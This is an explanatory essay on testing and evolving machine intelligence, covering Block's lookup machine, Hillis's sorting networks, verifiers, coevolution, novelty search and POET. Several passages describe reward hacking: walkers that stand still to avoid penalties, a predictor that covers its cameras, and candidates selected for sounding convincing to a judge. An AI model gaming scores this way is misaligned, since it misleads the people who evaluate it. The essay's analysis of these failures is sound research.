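EQU has four cases per bit, but most abilities that designers care about have far too many cases to test. One response is that having so many cases also makes fakery harder. A candidate that relies on tricks needs a new one for each kind of question, while a real ability handles them all, so if the test is broad enough, the ability should be the easiest way to pass. Descartes reasoned this way in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Test*. He thought that a machine would need a particular arrangement of its parts for every action, and could not in practice have enough arrangements for all the situations that reason can handle.

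Block imagined a machine designed for the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. A very large team of programmers lists every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next sentence. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it replies sensibly to anything the judge types.

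To estimate the size of the list, Block assumes there are about 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word sentences and makes the admittedly arbitrary assumption that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible strings. A machine could store less by keeping only one reply to each possible series of remarks by the judge. If the judge types 50 of the 100 sentences, it would still need about 10⁷⁵⁰ replies, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

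The computer scientist Hector Levesque makes the same point with arithmetic, where it is clearer what real ability would be. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), he imagines a person who can't add and must look up the sum of twenty ten-digit numbers in a book. The first number selects one of ten billion chapters, the second selects a section of that chapter, and so on, so the book needs 10²⁰⁰ entries. Even a storage device with 10²⁰ entries, about the most anyone could build when he wrote, would have a 10⁻¹⁸⁰ chance of containing the answer to a random question.

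A thin pamphlet could do the job instead, with a 100-entry table of single-digit sums and instructions for adding up each column and carrying to the next. Levesque argues that someone who memorises the pamphlet really does learn to add, even if they have never heard of addition. The important difference is that the pamphlet covers 10²⁰⁰ questions with only 100 entries and a few rules. Looking things up is not in itself a sign of fakery, since the pamphlet also includes a small lookup table.

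Block accepts that his machine may be physically impossible but says this doesn't affect his argument. He wants to show that intelligence is more than the capacity to behave intelligently, and for that the machine only has to be logically possible. Explaining why an actual program passed a test is a different problem, and there we can ignore explanations that require more atoms than the universe contains.

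Block's machine also fails if an hour-long test runs a minute over, because its list has run out. Block rightly replies that people have limits too, since they die, but a person's limit does not depend on how long the examiners planned to talk. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, also argues that what matters about the machine is the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not of its internal processes.

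### Real tests have patterns

These enormous numbers count all the possible test questions, but a candidate only has to answer the ones an examiner uses. If the examiner always draws from the same 1,000 sums, a candidate can pass with a table of 1,000 answers.

A test can also be broad in one respect and narrow in another. In the food experiment, different items were poisonous in different lifetimes, so the networks couldn't inherit the answers. But with strict alternation there are only two possible sequences of nutritious and poisonous items, one starting with each kind, so varying which items were poisonous didn't prevent a trick that depended only on their order. With two of each kind in random order every day, there are about 2 × 10²³ sequences over a 30-day lifetime.

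Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, from the 1960s, used patterns in conversation to imitate a psychiatrist with about 200 lines of code. It looked for key words, ranked by importance. If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, ELIZA would respond to "father" and ask what else came to mind about him. If it found no key word, it might return to something the person had said earlier. Block suspects that a mixture of stored replies and tricks like these could converse as well as an ordinary person. People get bored in long conversations, misread sentences and ramble, so the standard is not very high.

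Passing a test is also weaker evidence of ability when the candidate was built or selected to pass it. *The flawed Turing test* describes a hypothetical program that someone built to track rats through a city and that unexpectedly passes the Turing test. This would be good evidence of general intelligence, because nobody had shaped the program to pass. But the test is so well known that the first programs to pass will be ones that people built for that purpose. The problem is acute in evolutionary search, which keeps candidates only because they scored well. A test that played no part in selection is therefore better evidence than the fitness test, as long as it doesn't share the fitness test's patterns.

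The argument that ability becomes the "cheapest" way to pass also relies on an ambiguous word, since "cheapest" can mean the shortest program or the one a search can most easily reach. The logic function EQU can be written in 19 instructions, and Lenski and colleagues offered a large reward for it, but it never evolved unless simpler functions were rewarded too. A broad test can make faking impossible and still fail to produce the ability, because selection may never find a candidate that passes.

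### Where the knowledge comes from

Even if an evolved ability is genuine, much of the credit may belong to the programmers. The physicist David Deutsch is known for the view that knowledge has only two sources, Darwinian natural selection and human minds. *Deutsch's Theory of Knowledge*, a podcast episode about this "two sources hypothesis", asks whether an evolutionary program that makes a robot walk creates any knowledge. A believer in the hypothesis can say no, because the programmers supplied the knowledge when they chose the joints, the encoding and the score, and adjusted them until the robot walked. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's wit would be the wit of its programmers.

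This describes ELIZA well. It also describes Block's machine, whose programmers thought of every clever pun it makes. But Block thinks that if engineers give a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, the resulting intelligence belongs to the machine, just as ours belongs to us and not to our parents. A reasonable test, then, is whether anyone put the particular solution into the machine. Fogel and Chellapilla put no checkers strategy into their networks, so the case for crediting the two researchers with the networks' play is weak.

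It is also weak for an evolved walking figure that *Discover* magazine describes. The figure had virtual muscles and a neural network to control them, with 700 parameters to set. One of its makers, Reil, says the system was too complex for anyone to have found the settings by hand. Reil's team contributed a great deal, including a body capable of walking, but they can't have supplied 700 values they didn't know.

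An experiment could separate selection's contribution from the designers'. Researchers could take a robot built for some other job, with a control language that wasn't designed for walking, fill its program with random instructions, and select for walking. They would still choose the score, but the encoding and the starting programs would contain no knowledge of how to walk. If the robot came to walk, selection would deserve most of the credit. A failure would show much less, because when an encoding is chosen without regard to the task, good walkers may be possible but unreachable through a series of small improvements. Natural evolution didn't have to work with an arbitrary encoding, since its ways of building bodies had evolved too.

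Thompson's tone-detecting circuit comes fairly close to this experiment, since it began as random strings on a general-purpose chip. But Thompson brought in some of his own knowledge through the test, which he had redesigned to reward small improvements.

The Avida results are also mixed. In the organism that Lenski and colleagues took apart, 27 of the 35 instructions that EQU needed had arisen by mutation and were not written into the ancestor by a programmer. But EQU evolved only when the experimenters also rewarded simpler functions, which looks like a contribution of their own.

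In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) removed that contribution by rewarding harder functions no more than easier ones. Half of their populations also had parasites, which evolved along with their hosts. A parasite could infect a host only if both performed at least one of the same functions, and it then took 80 per cent of the host's processor time. Hosts therefore gained by switching to functions that the parasites didn't perform. EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without. The experimenters still chose the nine functions and the rules of infection, but the pressure towards harder functions came from the parasites. This makes it hard to believe that programmers supply all the knowledge in an evolved program, though they often supply more than they notice.

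Deutsch has a further objection, specific to thinking. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he reserves the word "thinking" for processes that can create new explanations. A thinking program would choose and revise its own goals, so no fixed criterion could define its correct output in advance. He concludes that programmers who want such a program will have to give up setting a testable objective and training the program to meet it. He also sees no reason to expect that a program is closer to being a person because it keeps a judge uncertain for longer.

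Deutsch is probably right about the judge, since a program can avoid detection for longer by adding more tricks. His conclusion about testable objectives is harder to accept, because natural selection did not favor explanations as such and still produced people who create them. On Deutsch's own account, the human brain evolved because it helped people preserve cultural knowledge, which they did by working out what others were trying to do and imitating them. Innovation brought almost no benefit for hundreds of thousands of years. So thinking arose under selection for something else, and a fitness test might conceivably produce it in the same indirect way. Deutsch objects to evolving thinkers in a virtual world because nobody knows how to do it without causing vast suffering, which is a reason not to try but doesn't suggest that the attempt would fail.

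If evolutionary search did produce a thinking program, the score wouldn't reveal it, because the score would be measuring something else. Deutsch shares Turing's expectation that people will know a thinking program when they see one. Experience with ELIZA casts doubt on this, since Weizenbaum's own secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

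## Checking a result one does not understand

In 1952 the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), published an article called "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?" He thought it could. If designers let a machine use information from its own experience, it can end up with more design than they put into it, because its surroundings supply the rest. Ashby used chess as an example to dispute a premise that a famous argument for the existence of God treats as self-evident, that a machine can't show more design than its maker gave it.

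Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, went on to propose machines that would solve problems too hard for their builders. He began by observing that ideas are easy to produce. By his calculation, the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, read as a series of left and right turns, spell out any given short equation over a hundred thousand times a second. A doodling child may write that cos²x + sin²x = 1, but will just as readily write that it equals 2. A mathematician can reject the second equation. In Ashby's view, finding an answer means selecting it from the possibilities, so a machine that selects better than its designer is more intelligent than its designer.

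Critics objected that a machine can select only what its designer made it select. Ashby replied that selection can happen in two stages. For example, a gardener chooses only the sieve, which then separates out the stones. Ashby measured selection in bits, where choosing one of N options takes log₂N bits. Choosing between two plumbers is a selection of 1 bit, but it determines a selection of 15.6 bits when a secretary looks up the chosen plumber's number in a directory of 50,000.

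By the same measure, keeping the better half of the candidates in an evolutionary search supplies at most 1 bit, and keeping the best one in 1,000 supplies about 10 bits. If the program only copies strings, without mutation or crossover, each round of keeping half can at most double a string's share of the population. Twenty rounds therefore select no more sharply than a single choice of one string in a million. Crossover can speed this up.

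Ashby wrote, in an aphorism published by the Cybernetics Society, that any system that selects better than chance does so "as a consequence of information received". In an evolutionary search, that information comes from running the candidates and scoring them. The designers don't need to have it beforehand, so they can get more out of the search than they put in. But the information is only about the score, which may measure the wrong thing.

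Ashby expected people to say that such a machine would take far too long, and he agreed that in the worst case it would. A problem with a thousand parts and a hundred options for each has 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. But if the machine can test each part separately, it needs only 100,000 trials, which take a little over a day at one a second. He thought most real problems lay somewhere in between.

### Sorting networks

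Daniel Hillis's work on sorting networks provided a good test of these ideas. A sorting network is a list of instructions for putting numbers in order. Each instruction, called an exchange, compares the numbers in two set positions and swaps them if the larger one comes first. The list is the same whatever the numbers are, so engineers can build it into a circuit. They want it to be as short as possible.

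Several experts had already been wrong about how few exchanges a sorting network for 16 numbers needs. In 1962 Bose and Nelson published a method that needed 65 and conjectured that it was the best possible. Two years later others reduced this to 63, which many people again took to be the limit. In 1969 Shapiro found a network with 62, and later that year Green found one with 60.

Hillis (1990), in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, used a population of 65,536 candidate sorting networks. Each candidate carried two versions of a list of 60 exchanges, like paired chromosomes. The network performed an exchange once where the two versions agreed and performed both exchanges where they differed, so it had between 60 and 120 exchanges. The initial candidates all started with the same 32 exchanges, copied from the best known networks, and their remaining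 exchanges were random. The program scored each network by the percentage of a random sample of inputs that it sorted correctly, and bred from the better half. It arranged the candidates on a grid and mated them with others nearby.

After as many as 5,000 generations, the best network had 65 exchanges, which only equalled the 1962 result. Usually one or a few equally good solutions had appeared early and spread until each filled a region of the grid. Crosses between regions didn't work, and progress stopped. The tests had also become nearly useless, because after the first few generations almost every network could sort almost every random input.

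Hillis then let the tests evolve as well, as a second population of "parasites", each consisting of 10 to 20 inputs. Each parasite shared a place on the grid with a network and was scored by how many of its inputs the network failed to sort. If many networks had the same flaw, parasites that exposed it multiplied, and those networks lost their advantage. Runs with parasites did not get stuck even after tens of thousands of generations. The best network had 61 exchanges, one more than Green's.

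The drop from 65 to 61 is weaker evidence for co-evolution than it appears, because Hillis gives only the best result for each method and the runs with parasites could go on for longer. He adds, however, that the runs with parasites were consistently better and faster. People had also worked out the 32 opening exchanges, which made up more than half of the winning network. Because the encoding allowed no fewer than 60 exchanges, the search could at best have tied with Green, unless one of the 60 had turned out to be unnecessary.

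Later searches did beat human designers. When Cartlidge and Bullock studied the problem in the early 2000s, the shortest known network for sorting 13 numbers had 45 exchanges and came from a co-evolutionary search. *Using Symmetry and Evolutionary Search to Minimize Sorting Networks* (Valsalam and Miikkulainen, 2013) reports networks that improve on half a century of published results. Valsalam and Miikkulainen used the symmetry of the problem to break it into easier parts before evolution began, so here too the designers contributed a good deal.

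### Why 65,536 tests are enough

Sixteen different numbers can arrive in about 21 trillion orders. Fortunately, nobody has to try them all. A network that correctly sorts every string of sixteen zeros and ones will correctly sort anything, and there are only 2¹⁶, or 65,536, such strings. (That this is also the size of Hillis's population is a coincidence. His computer had 65,536 processors.)

To see why, suppose that a network fails on some list of numbers, so that a larger number a comes before a smaller number b in its output. We can replace every input number that is at least a with 1 and every other number with 0, then run the network again. Whenever an exchange compares a 0 with a 1, it moves them exactly as it moved the original numbers. When it compares two equal symbols, their order makes no difference. The zeros and ones therefore end up where the numbers they replaced did, with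 a 1 in a's place before a 0 in b's place. The network thus fails on this string too, and since the string is one of the 65,536, a network that passes them all is correct.

A small case shows why it matters to try every string. A network can sort three numbers with three exchanges, comparing the first and second, then the second and third, then the first and second again. Without the last exchange, it still sorts seven of the eight strings, failing only on 110. But that one failure means it goes wrong whenever the smallest number starts in last place, which is a third of the time if the numbers are in random order.

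Random samples are even less reliable with sixteen numbers. A network that failed on only one of the 65,536 strings would pass twenty random tests more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Evolved tests are more likely to include the bad string, because a parasite that contains it leaves more offspring. But a network that passes all of them may still fail on a string they did not include, so the only way to be certain that it is correct is to test every string.

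A verifier is a procedure that establishes whether a result is correct without needing to know how it was found. Anyone can run the 65,536 strings through a network in a moment, and the answer stands even if the search that produced the network was full of bugs. The check also requires no insight into the network. In Web of Stories' *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, an interview recorded in 2016, Hillis recalls evolving programs that sorted numbers much more efficiently than any he could write. He could see every line of code but couldn't explain why the instructions worked. He suspects that some things can't be explained in the way people want, as a story of causes and effects. He mentions a roundworm whose few hundred nerve cells biologists have mapped completely, though they still can't say how it works.

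Sorting is an unusually convenient task because the requirement is complete and easy to state. The encoding also rules out GenProg's trick of returning an empty list, because exchanges can rearrange numbers but not delete them.

### Proof in place of testing

Most programs have too many possible inputs to test them all. A program that multiplies two 256-bit numbers has 2⁵¹² possible inputs, or about 10¹⁵⁴. A formal proof can cover all of them at once. It is a chain of logical steps from the text of the program to the conclusion that its output always meets a stated requirement, called the specification. Finding a proof can be very hard, but a fairly simple program can check each step.

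Web browsers depend on this kind of arithmetic for secure connections. Programmers used to write much of the code by hand to make it fast, and their occasional mistakes created security holes. Fiat Cryptography is a compiler, a program that translates readable code into code that a processor can run more directly. Its developers proved that its output always computes the right mathematical function, and all the major browsers now use it for parts of their security software. At first it left the last stage of translation to ordinary compilers, and the resulting code was much slower than the best handwritten code.

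A companion project, CryptOpt, makes up the lost speed by evolutionary search. It takes a program, makes small changes such as reordering two instructions, times each version on the actual processor and keeps the fastest. A checker then verifies that the fastest version computes the same function as the program Fiat Cryptography supplied. The developers proved the checker correct, so users don't have to trust the search or the ordinary compilers it replaced. Some of the resulting programs set speed records.

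CryptOpt works because its fitness score guides the search and a separate verifier decides whether to accept the result. Proof alone would make a poor fitness test for a search that starts from incorrect programs, because a proof checker would reject them all without showing which were closer to correct. CryptOpt instead starts with a correct program, makes only changes that are meant to keep it correct, and uses speed as the score. Hillis also separated the score from the verifier, and gave partial credit for inputs sorted. With this separation, an exploit in the score wastes computing time but can't get a wrong answer past the verifier.

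This approach has two limits. First, no procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they do the same thing. CryptOpt's developers therefore designed the search and the checker together, so that the search should never produce a correct program that the checker can't verify, but this restricts what the search can find. Second, a proof can miss effects that its model of the hardware leaves out. The approach would fail on Thompson's tone-detecting circuit, because a proof that treated its cells as logic gates would omit the effects the circuit depended on.

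The second limit is that a proof shows only that a result meets its specification, which may leave out something important. One could easily prove, for example, that GenProg's empty list was sorted. Ashby suggested using his amplifier to find a form of society that would remain stable with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income of £500 a year. He designed the machine to reject one arrangement after another and stop when the conditions held. They would also hold in a country that had expelled its unemployed and made it dangerous to report a crime.

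### A criterion for intelligence

Nobody has a specification of general intelligence, so nobody can prove that a program meets one. Members of the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology, ran into this problem in October 1997 in a thread called "Genius dogs". The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested that an algorithm short enough to fit on the back of an envelope might produce superintelligence, given enough hardware and contact with the world. Marttila (1997) quotes a version of this hypothesis in *Re: Genius dogs*. It says that it should be possible, in less than a week, to teach a person of ordinary intelligence who knows some basic programming to make an arbitrarily powerful computer with cameras, microphones and robot arms superintelligent.

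Sullivan (1997), in the same thread, thought that people already had the algorithm, which was to try many things, keep what worked best and repeat. He thought the difficulties lay in how to represent ideas and how to select them. On selection, Bostrom (1997) wrote in *Re: Genius dogs* that the programmer would need a formal criterion for deciding whether an evolved network was intelligent, because judging every network in person would take too long. A run the size of Hillis's has up to 328 million evaluations, which would take one person more than 600 years at one minute each, working day and night. Turing's experimenter, who was to judge each child machine personally, would have managed only a very small search.

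Bostrom also explained why an ordinary IQ test, such as Raven's Progressive Matrices, would be unsuitable. In Raven's test, people choose the piece that completes a pattern. If the same questions came up every time, he expected evolution to produce a network that could answer only those questions. The standard version has 60 questions with at most eight options each, so 180 bits are enough to store all the answers. That is about the amount needed to specify the last 28 exchanges of a 60-exchange sorting network, which is well within the reach of evolutionary search.

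Asking new questions in every generation would prevent systems from simply storing answers, but it would leave doubt about what the test measures. Ashby held that an intelligence test measures how far the tester and the subject think alike. He also thought a general intelligence was about as likely as a universal weapon, since behaviour that is wise in one environment can be foolish in another. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* takes the milder view that general intelligence exists, as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, but that no single number can represent it without arbitrary choices.

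Evolutionary search normally needs a single score for each candidate. Suppose one candidate scores 90 on reasoning and 30 on practical tasks, while another scores 55 and 60. If the two kinds of task count equally, the first wins by 60 to 57.5. If practical tasks count double, the second wins by about 58 to 50. The designers have to choose the weights, and over thousands of generations the population will come to reflect that choice.

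Channon (1996), in *The Evolutionary Emergence route to Artificial Intelligence*, had already argued for giving up the fitness test because we cannot specify what intelligence is. Others on the Extropians list proposed letting a simulated world do the selecting. Clark (1997), in *Genius Dogs*, passed on, at third hand, a proposal from the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler: fill a world with simple programs that must solve problems to get food, then leave it alone. The designers would not have to define intelligence, but someone would still have to decide which problems yield food, and the programs may find ways to get it without solving them.

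### Contests between candidates

A designer who can't define good play can still have candidates play each other. In principle, the test never becomes too easy, because the opponents improve too. Fogel and Chellapilla's checkers networks improved in this way, and so did Hillis's sorting networks when he gave them evolving opponents.

Selection needs differences in score, and a contest between two populations can stop producing them. Cartlidge and Bullock, in *Learning lessons from the common cold*, call this disengagement. It occurs when every member of one population beats every member of the other, so all the winners have the same score and so do all the losers. Selection can then no longer favor better individuals in either population, and random mutation gradually undoes what both have gained.

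They demonstrated it with a simple game. Each of 25 hosts was a string of 100 bits, and its strength was its number of ones. Each of 25 parasites had two such strings, and its strength was the number of positions where at least one string had a one. This gave the parasites an advantage, because with random bits a host averages 50 and a parasite 75. Both populations started with all zeros. In a typical run they improved quickly, then disengaged at around generation 75 and fell back to average strengths of about 50 and 75, where they stayed until roughly generation 450. When the parasites had three strings each, the populations disengaged almost at once and never recovered.

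Cartlidge and Bullock based their remedy on the common cold, which spreads best when its victims are well enough to go out. They gave parasites the highest score for winning three quarters of their games against hosts, and lower scores for winning more. The populations stayed engaged, and both reached a higher standard. They also tried the remedy on sorting networks for 13 numbers, with 30 runs for each condition. It clearly helped populations of 25, and helped larger ones progressively less. This fits their explanation, since a small population is more likely to be beaten outright, but they call the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive. Parasites that hold back may also stop the hosts from ever becoming perfect.

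A population evolved through contests can also cycle through the same strategies without improving. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, paper spreads when most players choose rock, then scissors spreads, then rock again. Each new favourite beats the one before, so every change looks like an improvement, but after three changes the population is back where it began. Someone who looks only at win rates against current opponents can't distinguish this cycle from progress.

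The digital organisms that Zaman and colleagues evolved with parasites mostly avoided the cycle of giving up a function when parasites learned to exploit it and taking it up again later, because the parasites kept their old abilities. A typical parasite could perform four or five functions, while most hosts performed only one, so a host had to find something new to escape. The experimenters checked this explanation by running a version in which only one mutant survived each round, which removed the variety that preserved old abilities. The hosts then became no more complex than hosts without parasites. Designers can get a similar effect to the parasites' retained abilities by keeping past champions and making every new candidate play them.

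Still, a candidate that beats every past and present rival may have specialised in exploiting their weaknesses. Cartlidge and Bullock could measure real progress on sorting because they could test candidates on inputs of zeros and ones. General intelligence has no such test, so the only evidence of progress would be the contests themselves.

### Prediction

Another possibility is to score candidates on how well they predict what happens next. Observation then provides unlimited right answers, so no examiner has to write them. Anything a candidate understands about its surroundings may help it predict them. Lawrence Fogel's group selected for prediction in the 1960s. Developers of language models also begin by training for it, with great success, though they mostly use gradient descent.

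The score can hide the abilities that designers want, because most of what happens is easy to predict. Suppose that a program predicts text word by word and is penalised log₂(1/p) bits for each word, where p is the probability it gave that word. Suppose one word in 10,000 depends on following a difficult argument. A program that follows the argument gives that word a probability of 1/2, and a program that doesn't gives it 1/1,000. The difference is about 9 bits on that word, but less than a thousandth of a bit per word on average. The second program could make up the difference by predicting punctuation slightly better. Selection would favour the easy improvements first, and a designer who saw only the average couldn't tell which kind of improvement had occurred.

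A good predictor of human writing also predicts human mistakes, so if most writers get a question wrong, the predictor scores better by getting it wrong too. Prediction also becomes a bad test once the candidate can act. The computer in Bostrom's hypothesis has cameras and robot arms, so it could predict everything its cameras will record by covering the lenses.

### Hard problems and assisted judges

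Designers could instead set hard problems whose answers they can check, such as theorems to prove or programs to write to a specification. If the verifier is sound and the problems are new each time, a candidate can't pass by luck or by storing answers. This tests ability better than an IQ test does, and a verified answer is useful even if the candidate that produced it isn't intelligent.

A verified result can't establish that a candidate has broad ability. Hillis's search equalled a method that experts had once believed to be the best possible, and nobody would call it intelligent. Success on a large collection of problems from many fields is harder to dismiss, but only fields with verifiers can contribute problems, which favours mathematics and programming over diplomacy or bringing up children. Among people, success at one kind of task is some guide to success at others, but this may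 not be true of an evolved candidate. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that excellent results on one type of task don't justify assuming a broad capacity. It adds that errors on seemingly obvious tasks don't by themselves rule out outstanding intelligence, so failures are hard to interpret as well.

Where there is no verifier, somebody has to judge, and the judge may understand less than the candidate does. Machines could help by finding faults and showing them to her. Hillis's parasites did something like this. It is hard to tell whether a sorting network of 61 exchanges sorts every input, but if a parasite produces an input that the network fails to sort, anyone can confirm the failure. With such help, a judge can reject many candidates whose faults she could not have found alone.

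If the helpers find nothing, she learns much less. If two helpers each miss a tenth of the bad candidates, and do so independently, only one bad candidate in a hundred gets past both. But helpers that descend from the same ancestors, or learned from the same examples, may well miss the same candidates, in which case the second adds nothing. Selection makes this worse over time, because candidates whose faults no helper can find leave more offspring. The parasites kept up with Hillis's networks because they were evolving too, and because every failure they exposed was real.

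That last condition is hard to meet outside mathematics and programming. A helper may object that an economic plan will cause a recession in ten years, and the candidate that proposed the plan may give a fluent reply. The judge can't run the economy forward to see who is right. If she sides with whichever sounds more convincing, the search will select for candidates that sound convincing.

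## Selection without a fixed target

Designers who can't define a mind, and can't be sure of recognising one, might try an evolutionary search without a target. Several researchers argue that this would also make success more likely, because rewarding progress towards a goal can lead the search away from it. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. The wearer has to push both fingers inwards before pulling them out, so a test that rewarded pulling them apart would reject the right first move.

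Researchers call such a score deceptive. A deceptive score can measure success perfectly and still mislead the search, because the candidates on the way to success score badly. The score that Krcah's toppling creatures exploited had a different fault, since it rewarded them for something other than jumping. The more ambitious the goal, the less guidance the score gives, according to *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, repeats Stanley and Lehman's extreme example of trying to breed human intelligence from bacteria by selecting those that do best on IQ tests. He adds that microwave ovens came from radar technology, and that nobody would have invented them by rewarding engineers for heating food a little faster each time.

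### Rewarding whatever is new

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, is an ordinary evolutionary search with a measure of novelty in place of the fitness test. The designer first decides how to describe a candidate's behaviour in numbers. For a robot in a maze, they used the coordinates of the place where it stopped. The program keeps an archive of behaviours that were unusual when they first appeared, and compares each new candidate with the archive and the current population. The candidate's novelty is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours:

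ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here x is the candidate's behaviour, μᵢ is its i-th nearest neighbour, and the sum runs over the k nearest. Lehman and Stanley set k to 15, according to *Solution and Fitness Evolution (SAFE)* (2022), and in the maze they squared the distances. If k were 3, a robot that stopped in a dead end, one unit from each of its three nearest neighbours, would have a novelty of 1. A robot that stopped in an empty part of the maze, ten units from each of its three nearest neighbours, would have a novelty of 100, even if it were much further from the exit.

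A behaviour joins the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold, so any one way of failing soon stops earning a reward. A two-legged robot can score well at first by falling over in new ways. Once the archive contains enough falls, the robot has to do something else, such as take a step. Lehman and Stanley also started with small neural networks and let them grow, so that simple behaviours would tend to appear before complicated ones.

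They tested the method on two mazes. The robot had six sensors for the distance to the nearest obstacles and four for the direction of the exit. In the harder maze, some dead ends led close to the exit, and the search had to build on robots that stopped much further away before it could find one that got out. The table shows how many runs produced a successful robot when selection favoured novelty, favoured stopping close to the exit, or was random.

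| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to exit | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tried |

(A later passage in *Abandoning Objectives* gives four successes for closeness on the hard maze instead of three.) On that maze, rewarding closeness did no better than picking parents at random. Selection for novelty also did better in an experiment with a simulated two-legged robot. In 50 runs, it produced robots that walked 4.0 metres in 15 seconds on average, against 2.9 metres when selection rewarded distance.

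The last row of the table shows how much novelty search depended on the walls. With two of them removed, a robot could score well by crossing the empty space in a slightly different direction from its predecessors, without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search can also fail in enclosed mazes if they are too hard. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) tested it on more mazes and reported 49 successful runs on the medium maze, 48 on the hard one, and 39 and 24 on two harder still.

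Novelty search also depends on how behaviour is described. Lehman and Stanley found that it could still solve the hard maze, though more slowly, when they divided the maze into four squares and recorded only which square a robot stopped in. When they recorded only the robot's distance from the exit, the search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs, because robots in different parts of the maze then counted as the same. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) calls the choice of description the most challenging part of the method, and *Agent Spaces* (2021) objects that this choice is subjective.

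### Pictures that nobody asked for

People can do the selecting instead. On the website Picbreeder, a visitor sees several pictures and picks the ones she likes, and the program then displays altered copies of them. Other visitors can continue from her results. One picture that emerged was a skull.

In slides for a workshop on innovation, Stanley describes trying to evolve target pictures automatically by scoring how closely each candidate resembled the target. After 30,000 generations the results were terrible. He argues that a more accurate measure of resemblance would have made them worse, because the skull picture that people had bred by choosing images themselves descended from pictures that did not look like skulls. People had chosen those earlier pictures because they found them interesting for other reasons.

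This is good evidence that selecting for resemblance to a distant target is a poor way to reach it. It doesn't show that Picbreeder's visitors could have produced a skull on request, because the skull became a target only after it existed. If enough people breed enough pictures, some will look like familiar objects. Picbreeder's success is much less encouraging for someone who wants to evolve a mind, because she has chosen her target in advance.

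Woolley and Stanley combined human choice with novelty search by letting a user pick out interesting robots in a deceptive maze. Other researchers developed quality-diversity algorithms, which keep the best candidate of each kind, such as the fastest tall robot and the fastest short one. Novelty search has no reason to improve a behaviour it has already found, whereas these algorithms continue to improve every kind. They also try the offspring of one kind as competitors in another, in case an improvement turns out to be useful elsewhere. (The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 program that rewrites its own code, likewise keeps an archive of earlier versions to build on.)

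### Evolving the problems as well

A search in a fixed maze can keep finding new places to stop, but it will only ever produce robots that can move around that maze. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, therefore evolved environments and agents together. Their environments were obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker, and a few numbers described each course, including gap width, stump height and ground roughness. Walkers earned points mainly for moving forward and lost 100 if they fell. A walker solved a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points.

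POET started with one flat course and one untrained walker, and then repeated three operations:

- It made altered copies of courses whose walkers scored at least 200. It kept a new course only if the walker from the original course scored between 50 and 300 on it, so that the course was neither too hard nor too easy, and it gave priority to unusual courses.
- It improved each walker on its own course with an evolution strategy.
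- It tried walkers on each other's courses, and replaced a course's walker whenever one from elsewhere did better.

To test whether the indirect route mattered, Wang and colleagues took courses that POET had generated and solved, and ran the same evolution strategy on each from scratch, five times per course. The best scores were 18 on wide gaps, 40 on rough ground and 14 on high stumps, all far below 230. The walkers learned to move forward and then stand still in front of a difficult obstacle until time ran out, which avoided the penalty for falling. Walkers also failed on many of POET's courses after training on a sequence of steadily harder courses leading up to them. Transfers between courses were essential to POET's success.

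The comparison is biased towards POET because it used only courses that POET had already solved. Like the skull, it shows that an indirect search can reach results that a direct one can't, but not that it will reach a result someone chose beforehand.

POET's courses also contained only a few types of obstacle. Clune, who helped design POET, notes that it could never generate a door, a lake or a game of chess. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, concedes that the original still had trouble balancing creativity and optimisation.

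### From obstacle courses to general intelligence

Clune regards POET as an early step towards what he calls AI-generating algorithms, which would produce general intelligence while leaving as little as possible for people to design. Such an algorithm would have to learn three things that researchers usually supply:

- the architecture of the neural network, meaning how its parts connect
- the procedure by which the network learns
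- the environments in which it learns, and the order in which it meets them

Researchers had worked on learned architectures and learning procedures for decades, but had done very little on generated environments, which Clune expected to be the hardest part. He stressed that the approach need not be evolutionary, since gradient methods could also direct the overall search.

Clune argues that this is the only approach certain to work, because it has already worked on Earth. The observation selection effect weakens his argument. He also thought, with considerable uncertainty, that AI-generating algorithms would reach general intelligence before systems people built piece by piece. So far, systems with largely human-designed architectures and training methods are well ahead.

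A program that generates environments needs a rule for deciding which ones to keep. Clune considers keeping those that make agents more intelligent, but intelligence has no agreed definition, and a score based on any definition would be useless for most early agents and deceptive for later ones. He has no settled answer, but tentatively suggests favouring environments that agents from other environments learn faster than new agents do, provided that the agents still have something to learn. He hopes that general intelligence will eventually emerge as the solution to one of the environments, and that "we will know it when we see it".

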